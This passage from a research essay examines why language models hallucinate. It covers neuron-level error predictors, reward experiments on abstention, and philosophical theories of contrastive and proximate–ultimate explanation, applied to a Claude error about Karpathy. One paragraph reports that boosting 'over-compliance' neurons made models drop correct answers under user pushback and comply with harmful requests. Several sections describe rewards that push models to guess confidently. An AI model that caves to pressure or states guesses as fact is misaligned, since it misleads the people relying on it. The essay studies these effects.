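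Gao and colleagues then applied the classifiers, without retraining them, to the corresponding base models. The classifiers still separated right from wrong answers better than chance in all six models. On trivia in the Mistral models, they rated a wrong answer as more likely to be a hallucination than a right one more than 86% of the time. Instruction tuning had also changed the weights of the neurons the classifiers use less than those of most other neurons.

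These results suggest that the neurons' link with errors goes back to pretraining. Gao and colleagues also present the results as evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument about why base models err. But that argument concerns how often a model must err, and it would hold even if no neuron predicted which answers were wrong. Post-training could also have changed the neurons' role, even though their weights stayed stable, by altering how later layers respond to them.

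The classifier uses activity from the words of the answer, so it could help a developer flag or withdraw an answer. The model would need an earlier signal to start a response with "I don't know."

Increasing the neurons' activity made models more likely to accept false premises and misleading passages, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Reducing it generally had the opposite effect, although some models responded erratically. Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as encoding "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. If they are right, the neurons predict hallucinations partly because they reflect how readily a model answers, and not only what it does not know. This interpretation is harder to apply to a base model, which has not been trained to satisfy requests.

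*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial replication on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. For Gemma, a classifier using a handful of neurons ranked wrong answers above right ones 81% of the time on trivia, 97% on biomedical questions and 63% on a set of questions from web searches. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected across these tests were strongly correlated with others that the classifier had left out, and none was selected in all three. Apparently many neurons carry the same information, and the classifier picks a somewhat arbitrary sample of them.

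Suppressing nine of the neurons lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so about one point of the drop was specific to those nine. The study counts explicit refusals as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the model declining to answer more often. Either way, a few neurons that predict hallucinations well need not have much effect on them, as Che and Li found for single entity features.

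### What happens to the signal when the reward changes

Ideally, researchers would train copies of a model with different rewards for abstaining and then compare their internal activity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They varied the abstention reward and compared the resulting behaviour with what signals from the original model could achieve. In a separate experiment, they rewarded only accuracy and examined internal activity before and after training.

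They used the ternary reward from Wei and colleagues to train two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they left the original models unchanged and estimated the confidence of each answer with semantic entropy, an external method that samples several answers to a question and measures how much they differ in meaning. They then withheld the least confident answers until both methods answered the same share of questions.

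On average, 84.6% of the answers withheld by the outside method were wrong. When the trained models abstained, the original models had been wrong 84.3% of the time. So training a model to abstain did no better at picking out its wrong answers than a method that used only the unchanged model's own outputs. (A cruder measure of confidence, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, reached only 59.5%.)

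This comes closest to directly answering whether training creates the signal. Training seems mostly to have connected existing information to the response. The trained models did have a lower error rate, but this came from better answers, with a net gain in right answers equal to about 5% of the questions they answered. However, similar averages don't prove that both methods picked the same questions or relied on the same internal features.

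The experiment that rewarded accuracy alone used the binary reward, which treats an abstention as a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points. In Llama, confidence measures based on the model's outputs often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe of the model's internal activity retained this ability fairly well when Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. A reward that punishes abstention can therefore make a model's outputs a worse guide to whether its answers are right, while leaving much of that information inside the model.

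They then used the refitted probe to withhold doubtful answers from the accuracy-trained models. At the same share of questions answered, the error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than for the models trained to abstain, although this approach did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Developers may be able to use a model's internal signals without training it to abstain.

The size of the reward for abstaining also mattered less than one might expect. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 or 0.5 changed the share of questions answered by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. By contrast, Wei and colleagues saw abstention rise from about 15% to 34% over the same range of rewards, in a test where Llama could consult documents. Evidently, a model that has a signal of its own ignorance does not always adjust when the reward changes.

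*Abstention as an Action* (2026) attributes such failures to training dynamics and presents this as a caveat to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend. If every sampled response to a question is an abstention, they all receive the same reward, which provides no signal for changing the model's behaviour. The model can then keep abstaining even on questions where its internal activity would favour an answer.

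Training can damage a model's internal signal of what it does not know. In *SEAT* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on PISTOL, a set of invented facts. Before fine-tuning, the model's internal activity clearly separated questions about common facts from questions about invented ones. Afterwards, it no longer separated questions about facts the model knew from questions in TOFU, a different set of invented facts, which the model hadn't learned. The model also began to answer questions it would previously have declined.

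The researchers hypothesize that ordinary fine-tuning moves the model's internal activity too far from the patterns its earlier abstention relied on. Their own method, which updates only a small share of the parameters and makes some other changes, preserved abstention better. If the hypothesis is right, a model that learns new facts can lose the internal distinction behind its abstention as well as the habit of saying "I don't know".

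*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option makes models abstain on problems they can solve. This is a reason to judge a signal of uncertainty by whether it separates right from wrong answers, not by how often the model abstains.

### The argument that there is nothing to connect

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that no change in rewards or benchmarks can fix hallucination, because transformers have no representation of their own ignorance. A transformer always computes a next token and has no mechanism for withholding one. On this view, a transformer cannot abstain and can only do what Kalai and colleagues call guessing.

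They also reject the idea that token probabilities measure knowledge. A low probability means a continuation has little precedent in the training text, and a high one means it fits common patterns, whether or not it is true. They accept that a model can learn to produce "I don't know", but regard this as another text pattern that certain contexts trigger. Rewards could make the pattern more common without giving the model any basis for deciding when it is appropriate.

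The argument about withholding output is weak, since "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens that the model can produce instead of a date. But the wider argument doesn't depend on it. If a model can rely only on the statistics of text, a falsehood that fits those statistics as well as the truth may produce the same internal activity, in which case a reward can't teach the model to respond differently to the two.

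This claim conflicts with the steering results if it is meant to cover all hallucinations. Gemma's activity differs between real and invented names, and changing that activity changes whether the chat model abstains. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that such features track only how familiar a name is from text. That is probably right, but familiarity is still useful evidence of whether the model knows an arbitrary fact. A model can't know a person's birthday if nothing in the corpus indicates it, so a sign that the corpus contains little about that person is also a sign that the model doesn't know the birthday.

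The reward experiments by Wei and colleagues provide another test. With the ternary reward, Llama abstained on nearly half of the questions it had to answer from memory. If it had abstained at random, its share of right answers would have been about 17.8 points lower than with the binary reward, but it was only 5.7 points lower. The two models come from separate training runs, so the comparison isn't exact, but such a small drop is very hard to explain if the model had no basis for deciding when to abstain.

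Ackermann and Emanuilov's empirical support comes from a Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured body of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails the check. They report that the oracle prevented all false answers across several domains, while prompting and fine-tuning left some. They conclude that it supplies something the transformer lacks.

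It does supply the facts, but its success doesn't show that the model has no signal of what it doesn't know. An examiner with the answer key can catch every wrong answer without learning whether the students knew which of their answers were guesses. To find that out, the examiner would have to check whether the students were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

The probes used by Zhang and colleagues are a test of that kind. Like the oracle, a probe sits outside the model and blocks doubtful answers. Researchers fit it using examples of right and wrong answers, but it judges a new answer from the model's internal activity alone. Since it reduces false answers without consulting a database, that activity must contain some information about which answers are wrong. The probe is much less reliable than a complete database would be, so Ackermann and Emanuilov may still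 be right that eliminating false answers altogether requires outside checks.

### Which errors the signal misses

Some hallucinations do fit the structural argument well. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model has plenty of information about Obama, and Chicago is strongly associated with him. This wrong answer may come from the same process of recall that produces the paper's example of a correct one, that he studied in Chicago. In contrast, a model that names Portland as the birthplace of an obscure person may have recalled nothing about her.

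To separate such errors, they asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 factual sentences. They then blocked the models from using information from the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if this change was larger than the average for right answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

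Next, they tested how well various signals separate each type of error from right answers. Each figure is how often a signal ranked an error and a right answer in the correct order, so 50% is chance.

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity at the subject's name | 91% | 65% | 81% | 57% |
| Attention to the name | 92% | 58% | 87% | 58% |
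| Activity at the last token | 93% | 69% | 92% | 63% |
| Probability of the answer | 86% | 49% | 89% | 46% |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 87% | 48% | 84% | 52% |

The probability of an answer does not help distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers. This is a problem for the rule "answer only if your confidence exceeds t", since a threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same probability. The internal signals separate them slightly better, but not well enough to rely on.

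How the researchers defined the categories explains some of the contrast. Associated hallucinations are by definition the errors that depend heavily on the subject, so their attention patterns were bound to resemble those of right answers. But activity at the name and at the last token also looked similar, and the researchers didn't use that activity to sort the errors.

Cheang and colleagues then tried to teach Llama to abstain by fine-tuning it. After training on unassociated hallucinations and correct answers, it abstained on 82% of new unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of associated ones. It also abstained on 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so it was no more likely to abstain on associated hallucinations than on correct answers. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised abstention on them only to 33%.

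Associated hallucinations are more common for famous subjects. Among the subjects with the fewest page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and only 1% were associated. Among the most viewed, 52% were right, 34% were unassociated hallucinations and 14% were associated. If the abstention rates from the fine-tuning experiment applied to this group, the error rate among answered questions would fall from 48% to about 31%, and about 62% of the remaining errors would be associated hallucinations. This calculation is rough because the researchers didn't measure abstention separately for each group, but it illustrates how training can remove many hallucinations and leave the ones that are hardest to detect.

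The same limit applies to the circuit account. If a known-entity feature mainly indicates that a name is familiar, it should be active when a model wrongly gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace. Strengthening the link between unfamiliarity and abstention wouldn't prevent that error. The Karpathy error may be partly of this kind, since Claude named a famous paper closely associated with his field.

Models also make errors on questions they can answer. Simhi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on internal activity to separate right answers, errors from ignorance and errors made despite knowledge. The classifiers did well above chance, and one trained on errors from one style of prompt could predict errors under another, so at least some errors made despite knowledge can be detected from internal activity. But different models make such errors on different questions, and classifiers trained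 on a model's own errors detected them better than ones trained on generic data.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) identifies cases in which a model knows enough to answer correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty. These errors also occur in large models, and existing methods that rely on uncertainty fail to address them. Uncertainty predicted hallucination less well in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Abstaining would be the wrong remedy for these high-certainty errors, because the model could have answered correctly.

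The internal signal therefore works well for obscure or invented subjects, ranking an error above a right answer about nine times in ten in the better tests. It works poorly when a model confidently attaches the wrong fact to a famous subject, where the figure falls to between six and seven in ten. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues mostly got better predictions from larger models, especially for invented things, but didn't separate out errors driven by strong associations. For unfamiliar subjects, post-training seems mainly to teach a model whether to say that it doesn't know, using a distinction it already learned in pretraining. For errors like the one about Obama's birthplace, post-training would have to teach the model the right fact or give it a way to check.

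## Are the two accounts answering different why-questions?

Lindsey and colleagues explain Claude's false answer about Karpathy's paper in two ways. Pretraining made guessing natural for the model, and a circuit that usually suppresses guesses failed. The researchers see no conflict between these explanations, and there may be none, because "Why did Claude name that paper?" can express several questions. Philosophers have developed ways to tell such questions apart, which also help to find places where two explanations only seem compatible.

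### Facts and foils

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen discusses the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" It might mean why Adam ate the apple rather than some other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question. Van Fraassen concludes that a why-question has the form "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is a set of alternatives that speakers usually leave unstated. He credits the idea to unpublished work by Bengt Hannson from 1974.

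Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, calls the alternative that didn't happen a foil, and gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in another year, while the government's failure to stock food may explain why it struck India rather than another country. A farmer who blames the drought and an official who blames the lack of food reserves needn't disagree.

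Lipton argues that explaining a contrast requires citing a cause that made the difference between the fact and the foil. Suppose Smith has paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, but only if Jones never had syphilis. Lipton models this on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a way of finding causes by comparing a case where something happens with a similar case where it doesn't.

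Explaining why Claude answered rather than abstained takes more than explaining the answer and noting that Claude couldn't do both. Lipton makes the general point with the example of a race at high altitude. The altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie, if Johnson runs well in thin air and Christie doesn't. It doesn't explain why Johnson beat Williams, who also runs well in thin air, even though Johnson's win ruled out a win by either of them. Similarly, Claude's association between Karpathy and deep learning helps explain which title it produced, but not why it produced a title rather than abstaining.

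Lindsey and colleagues find it unsurprising that Claude, once committed to answering, named a famous deep learning paper. They say they want to know why it didn't recognise that it lacked an answer, and they approach this by comparing the question about Karpathy with one about Batson, which Claude declined to answer. Lipton describes the same substitution of one case for another. People who want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy ask why he, rather than Jones, has paresis, because they can't observe a healthy Smith.

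Jones is an imperfect substitute because he will differ from Smith in many other ways, and Batson differs from Karpathy in more than one respect. But with a language model, researchers can run the same prompt again with one thing changed, which comes close to the comparison that Lipton considers out of reach for Smith. When Lindsey and colleagues greatly lowered Claude's known-answer and known-entity features, Claude abstained on the Karpathy question.

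In their reward experiments, Wei and colleagues make a similar comparison on a larger scale, between copies of a model whose training differed only in the reward for abstaining. Both accounts can therefore explain why a model answers rather than abstains by comparing it with an altered version of itself. The alteration is to the model's activity during a response in the circuit account and to its earlier training in the incentive account.

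### Five questions about one wrong answer

The Karpathy answer raises at least five contrastive questions:

| Question | Incentive account | Circuit account |
|---|---|---|
| Why a false answer rather than "I don't know"? | Training and evaluation favoured guessing over abstention | Known-answer features suppressed the "can't answer" features |
| Why a false answer rather than the right one? | An answer only for facts that are rare in the corpus | No answer |
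| Why that paper rather than another? | Explains only why the guess was plausible | No answer |
| Why for Karpathy and not for Batson? | No direct answer | Known-answer features were active for one name and not for the other |
| Why do such errors persist across developers? | Developers use similar objectives and compete on the same benchmarks | No answer |

Both accounts fully address only the question of why Claude didn't abstain, so that is where a conflict between them could arise.

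Neither account explains well why Claude failed to give the right answer. The theorem about singletons concerns facts that occur once or not at all, but Karpathy's papers are widely cited, so their titles presumably occur many times in a large corpus. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model, may never have learned the titles, or it may have learned them and failed to recall them, as Llama did when it named the wrong national animal for Greenland. A user who complains about a wrong answer may mostly want to know why the model didn't give the right one.

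The link between Karpathy and deep learning also only partly explains the choice of paper. It explains why the model named a deep learning paper rather than one on chemistry, but not why it named the ImageNet paper rather than another well-known one.

The comparison with Batson favours the circuit account because both responses come from the same training, so training can't be what made them differ. A fuller incentive account might still add to the explanation. Guesses about famous people are right more often, so rewarding right answers encourages guessing about them more, and training could teach a model to treat the two names differently. Training would then explain why the circuit distinguishes Karpathy from Batson, and the circuit would explain why the two prompts had different results.

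*Explanation's Many Contrasts* defines foils as possibilities that did not come true. Claude did abstain about Batson, so that abstention isn't a foil by this definition. The Batson case is better treated as evidence about why Claude answered the Karpathy question than as a separate puzzle.

A circuit in Claude cannot explain why models from other companies also make things up. Even if every company's models contained a similar circuit, we would still need to explain why they all had one. Shared objectives and benchmarks are the right sort of answer, but they could still be wrong. Van Fraassen discusses Hannson's proposal that an answer is good if, given that answer, the fact is more probable than the alternatives are on average. He replies with an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so "he took vitamin C" passes Hannson's test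 even if the vitamin does nothing.

Readers could make the same mistake with the survey of benchmarks by Kalai and colleagues if they infer that binary grading causes hallucination because the two occur together. Models might hallucinate just as much under a different scoring rule. The experiments on small models address this doubt for rewards during training, but not for leaderboards.

The right response to a why-question is sometimes to deny something it presupposes, which van Fraassen calls a correction. Asking what switched off a model's tendency to abstain presupposes that the model had one. Some models in Brzezinka's tests never abstained, and for them the right response may be that they had no such tendency.

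Sorting explanations by question can also make it too easy to accept them all. Kitcher and Salmon argue that van Fraassen's theory either lets anything explain anything or needs constraints that commit him to a kind of objective explanatory virtue he rejects. Van Fraassen does require a factor to be scientifically relevant before context can pick it out as the explanation. On either view, answering a different question from other accounts isn't enough to make an account correct.

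### Changing one cause while keeping another fixed

Compatible explanations may still be hard to combine. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson about a fatal road accident. A carriage-builder blames the brakes, and a civic planner blames the tall shrubbery at the bend. The planner imagines the accident with the shrubbery gone and the brakes still faulty, while the carriage-builder imagines it with good brakes and the shrubbery still there. Each keeps fixed what the other changes, so in van Fraassen's view we can't simply add their answers together.

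The incentive and circuit accounts differ from this pair because training caused the circuit, whereas the shrubbery didn't cause the faulty brakes. A researcher can change Claude's features without changing its training history, but changing the reward would affect the model's answer to a given prompt only by changing its weights.

Any reward-based explanation therefore implies some internal difference, although it doesn't specify which. A circuit-based explanation depends less on knowing how training rewarded the model. Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) makes the general point that we can know the cause of something without knowing what caused that cause. If known-answer features did suppress an abstention about Karpathy, that would explain the error even if nobody ever discovered how training produced those features.

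### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists have a standard distinction for causes related in this way. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four equally legitimate causes. One was that the bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Another was that its species' history had given it a genetic constitution that made it respond to the right signals. Mayr called such causes ultimate and described them as "causes that have a history" (quoted in *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*, The Philosophers' Magazine).

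Proximate causes are immediate and mechanical. In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) give the example of day length affecting hormone concentration in a bird's brain. They also quote Mayr's complaint that biologists had often argued about the cause of something when one meant the proximate cause and the other the ultimate cause. The distinction was not entirely new, as Scientific American's *The New Meanings of How and Why in Biology?* traces a similar division between "how" and "why" questions to 1937.

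On this view, the circuit is a proximate cause of Claude's answer, and the incentives in its training are ultimate causes. Lindsey and colleagues encourage this comparison with biology by noting that simple training algorithms produce complicated mechanisms, much as evolution's simple principles produce intricate organisms. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, goes further in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), adapting a famous remark about evolution to argue that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, an algorithm central to training.

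Mayr also warned that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?", and that evolutionary biologists mean "how come?". The incentive account requires only that training made guesses more likely, and a model trained that way can keep guessing when its answers aren't scored. The word "incentive" suggests the "what for?" reading, in which Claude guesses in order to collect points, but the account doesn't assume this.

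According to Laland and colleagues, migration suited Mayr's purpose partly because it has a fairly clear baseline. The ancestors of birds were flightless, so migration is probably a later development that needs explaining. For hallucination, the baseline depends on the stage of training. A base model normally guesses, so abstention needs explaining at that stage, but Claude as an assistant seems to abstain by default, which means its answer about Karpathy needs explaining instead.

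The incentive account is mostly about why guessing arose and why developers haven't trained it away. The circuit account is about why a safeguard failed in a particular case. Some of the apparent disagreement between them may come from what each takes for granted.

The Dutch biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen divided the subject further in *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963). He asked how a behaviour works, how it develops in the individual, what it is good for and how it evolved. In *Machine Behaviour* (2019), Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed studying machines with the same four questions. They can be applied to a model that guesses as follows:

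| Tinbergen's question | Applied to guessing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which internal activity makes the model answer or abstain? | Attribution graphs and steering |
| Development | How did training give this model its tendency to guess? | Reward experiments on small models |
| Function | What does guessing gain? | The scoring rules of benchmarks |
| Evolution | Why has guessing lasted from one generation of models to the next? | Developers advertise their benchmark scores, but there is little direct evidence |

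The incentive account covers three of the four rows, but evidence for its claims in one row may give little support to its claims in another. For example, the proof that abstaining never scores best under binary grading concerns function and doesn't show how any particular model came to guess.

The table also shows a problem with calling every incentive an ultimate cause. Biologists usually count an individual's development as a proximate cause, and a reward that adjusts one model's weights is more like learning within an animal's lifetime than natural selection over many generations.

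### Triggers, wiring and levels of detail

Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, from *Explaining Behavior* (1988), suits a single trained model better. When a room cools and a thermostat turns on the heater, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, because it explains why a fall in temperature turns on the heater instead of, say, ringing a bell.

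In the Karpathy case, the question containing his name is the trigger. Training is the structuring cause because it shaped the circuit that links the question to the response. Replacing Karpathy's name with Batson's changes the trigger and affects one response, while changing the reward during training alters the circuit and could affect thousands.

A scoring rule can play either role. During training, it helps structure the model. In an open-rubric test, the rule also appears in the prompt, where it may trigger an abstention if training has made the model responsive to such instructions. Epoch AI's assurance that wrong answers carry no penalty is another trigger. If a model guesses more after reading that assurance, this is evidence about how it responds to instructions, not evidence that training rewarded it for guessing.

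The incentive account is also far less detailed than the circuit account, but Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's *In Defence of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992) argues against preferring an explanation because it is more detailed. Suppose water boils in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. One explanation traces the molecules that broke the glass. Another is that the water was boiling, which made it almost certain that some molecules would break it. The second explanation is less detailed but also applies to other flasks, which different molecules cracked.

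A binary reward may work like the boiling water. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the reward nearly eliminated abstention in both Llama and Qwen when they answered from memory. The reward explains this drop whether or not the same features changed in both models. A researcher who traced the change only in Llama would miss what the two models have in common, but would need to know more than the reward to work out which features to adjust in either model.

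But boiling explains the crack because it makes a crack almost inevitable. Binary grading on public benchmarks does not make guessing inevitable, since gpt-5-thinking-mini often abstained on SimpleQA. Benchmarks may make guessing more likely, but explaining why a particular model guesses also requires knowing what else its developer did.

### Choosing among models and changing one model

A dispute about natural selection helps separate two of the ways scoring could lead to guessing. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why every child in the room can read at that level. It doesn't explain why any particular child can, since she already could before she was admitted. Sober argued that natural selection similarly explains the make-up of a population but not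 why an individual has its traits.

A leaderboard works like the admission rule when a developer uses it to choose among finished models. If developers release bold models and discard cautious ones, that selection explains why users mostly encounter bold models. It doesn't explain why o4-mini attempted 99% of the SimpleQA questions, since the model would have attempted them even if OpenAI had never released it. Rewards work more like reading lessons, because they change the individual model.

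If Sober is right, the leaderboard explanation can't compete with the circuit account, because it concerns which models reach the public, while the circuit account concerns why a given model answered a given question. Only the claim about rewards concerns the same response as the circuit account.

Karen Neander objected in *What Does Natural Selection Explain?* (1988) that selection is cumulative. When selection makes one variant common, it changes which further variants are likely to appear, and so helps explain the traits of later individuals. Sober rejected this, and the argument has continued.

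Neander's point applies quite well to language models, because developers rarely build a model from nothing. Suppose a model that tends to guess does well on a leaderboard, and its developer reuses the data and reward settings for the next model. The earlier choice would then partly explain why the next model guesses. This depends on what developers carry over between models and why, which outsiders usually can't check.

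Reinforcement learning follows Neander's pattern within a single model, because each round selects among responses from a model that earlier rounds have already changed. Selection among responses therefore does explain a trait of the individual model. The relevant distinction is between choices that affect how a model responds and choices that only determine whether anyone uses it, rather than between selection and other causes.

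### When the mechanism changes the incentive

Laland and colleagues argue that Mayr's distinction works less well when a trait affects its own selection. It works better for bird migration, because migrating birds don't change the seasons. But peacocks evolved their tails because of peahens' preferences, which evolved along with the tails. Earthworms alter the soil they live in, and the altered soil affects which earthworms survive. In such cases, proximate processes become part of the ultimate explanation.

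In reinforcement learning, the effect of a reward also depends partly on the mechanisms a model already has, because the model generates the responses that receive the rewards. If a model never abstains, there are no abstentions to reinforce, so a reward for abstaining would have little effect until some appeared. The same reward could quickly change a model that already abstains occasionally.

If a developer used a language model to assign rewards, as WildBench uses one to assign scores, the grader's internal workings would help determine which guesses were rewarded. The grader would be a little like the peahen, since training would have shaped its preferences.

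Dickins and Barton (2012) reply in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction* that Laland and colleagues rely on the distinction they criticise, and that standard theory already covered their examples. In a follow-up, *More on how and why*, Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues accept that the distinction "retains explanatory value", but object to the belief it encouraged, that the development of individuals is irrelevant to evolutionary questions.

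For hallucination, the corresponding mistake would be to think one can predict the effect of a new scoring rule without studying what happens inside the model. Raising the reward for abstaining had much less effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments than in Wei and colleagues', so something else about the models, the training or the tests must explain the difference.

### Just-so stories

*Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay by Saphra in The Gradient, criticises researchers who explain a finished model without asking how training produced it, and so risk telling what she calls just-so stories. A structure inside a model may be a side effect of training or may have lost its original function, like the human tailbone. Saphra accepts that studying a finished model can establish some things, such as which properties activate a neuron, but she recommends repeating the analysis on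 copies saved during training.

Saphra gives an example in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. Some language models that fill in missing words have attention heads that follow grammar, for instance by linking a verb to its subject. Earlier researchers had observed these heads and found that removing them did more damage than removing others. But across 25 models trained from different random starting points, Saphra and her colleagues found no significant correlation between how strongly the heads followed grammar and the models' grammatical ability.

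During training, the structure appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. Encouraging the structure made both changes come earlier, while suppressing it kept the model's grammar poor. Studying only the finished models had given a misleading picture of how the structure mattered.

The evidence for the circuit account comes mostly from observing finished models and intervening on them, and Saphra considers both kinds of evidence incomplete. Some studies compare base models with assistants, but comparing two stages does not show how the circuit formed. Kendiukhov (2025) reviews a growing body of research that does follow circuits through training.

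Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude's circuits as "designed to prevent the model from hallucinating". This is a claim about what the circuits are for, which graphs of a finished model can't establish. The known-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found in a base model may exist because they help to predict text, and abstention may have come to depend on them only later. Lindsey and colleagues suggest a similar history for refusals of harmful requests. They found very few refusal features when they trained their feature-finding tools only on pretraining text, so they suspect that fine-tuning connects many separate ideas of harm to a general refusal.

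The incentive account can also produce just-so stories, because one can think of a reward that would have encouraged almost any habit of a model. Most of the increase in invented citations that Naboulsi measured came before the developers used preferences or rewards, even though invented citations seem like a clear example of a habit that rewards encouraged.

### What the word "complementary" can hide

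*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the search for mechanisms as one of several kinds of explanatory project. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. That requirement is easy to neglect when two accounts are treated as answering separate questions and nobody expects to compare them.

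Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, list three "complementary explanations" of hallucination. One is Kalai and colleagues' argument about training and scoring. Another is a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The third is that human raters reward models for agreeing with them. Müller and colleagues don't list the circuit account, although they mention evidence that models have internal signals of uncertainty.

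The apparent contradiction between the first two explanations may be mostly about definitions. The proof that hallucination is inevitable counts any output that differs from the correct one as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know" when an answer exists. Kalai and colleagues, who deny that hallucination is inevitable for finished assistants, don't count abstentions as errors. Calling the explanations complementary without explaining this difference might leave a reader believing both that abstention can prevent hallucination and that hallucination is unavoidable.

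The incentive and circuit accounts of the Karpathy answer are less in tension, but their compatibility is not evidence for either. The circuit account would be wrong about this answer if the known-answer features were too weak to suppress an abstention, and the incentive account would be wrong if Claude's training did not favour guessing in such cases. One could be wrong while the other is right, and Claude's mistake could also have a cause that neither describes.

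## Where can the two accounts still disagree?

Even if both accounts are partly right, they can disagree about how many errors each explains, which ones, and what developers should change. An invented example shows why dividing errors between them is hard even with complete data.

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and can answer 600 of them. Its familiarity signal is active on 95% of those 600 and wrongly active on 20% of the other 400. When it guesses on a question it can't answer, it is right 5% of the time.

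If the model answers only when the signal is active, it answers 570 of the 600 answerable questions and guesses on 80 others, getting four of those right. If it always answers, it gets all 600 right, plus 20 lucky guesses. The table also shows a repaired signal, which is active on exactly the 600 answerable questions.

| Policy | Signal | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Binary score | Score with a one-point penalty |
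|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | Faulty or repaired | 620 | 380 | 0 | 620 | 240 |
| Answer when the signal is active | Faulty | 574 | 76 | 350 | 574 | 498 |
| Answer when the signal is active | Repaired | 600 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 600 |

With the faulty signal, binary grading favours always answering, and a one-point penalty favours following the signal. A much smaller penalty would be enough, because a model that always answers gets only 46 of the 350 questions where the signal is inactive right, or about 13%. A confidence target of 13% corresponds to a penalty of about 0.15 points, and any higher target favours abstaining on those questions.

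The division of the 380 errors between the faulty signal and the policy of always answering, which a binary reward encourages, depends on which the developer fixes first. If the developer first trains the model to follow its signal, errors fall from 380 to 76, and repairing the signal then removes the other 76. On this calculation, the policy accounts for 80% of the errors and the signal for 20%. But if the developer repairs the signal first, errors stay at 380 because the model still answers every question. Changing the policy then removes all 380, so the policy seems to account for 100%.

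The ambiguity would be complete if the signal were worse and active on every question, because following it would then be the same as always answering. The developer's first change, whichever it was, would remove no errors, and the second would remove all of them.

### Apportioning errors between causes

Geneticists know this problem from arguments about nature and nurture. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (1974) imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much each contributed by measuring the mortar and bricks. Lewontin argues that when causes interact in this way, nobody can assign each one a share of a single result.

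Biologists had tried to avoid the problem by asking how much of the variation in height across a population goes with genetic differences, rather than how much of one man's height is due to his genes. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on which genes and environments are common in that population. Genetic variation can look unimportant just because everyone has the same version of a crucial gene.

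A survey of language models could mislead in the same way. Suppose an analyst collects hallucination rates from fifty models and measures how much of the variation their training rewards explain. If all fifty developers used the same binary reward, the rewards would explain none of the variation, no matter how much a different reward would have changed the models.

Lewontin was especially worried about what people would infer about remedies. A simple change in the environment can alter a trait even if it is entirely heritable in a population. Otherwise, he points out, inborn disorders of metabolism would be incurable. Similarly, even if signal quality accounted for all the variation in hallucination among today's models, a new scoring rule might still greatly reduce their errors. The philosopher Northcott, writing more than thirty years later, extends this criticism but keeps the comparison,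 proposing a different measure of causal strength.

The contributions of some causes can be separated. Sober's 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility* asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. This question makes sense in classical physics because one law gives the force due to mass and another gives the force due to charge. No comparable law gives the number of errors a reward produces independently of the model it trains.

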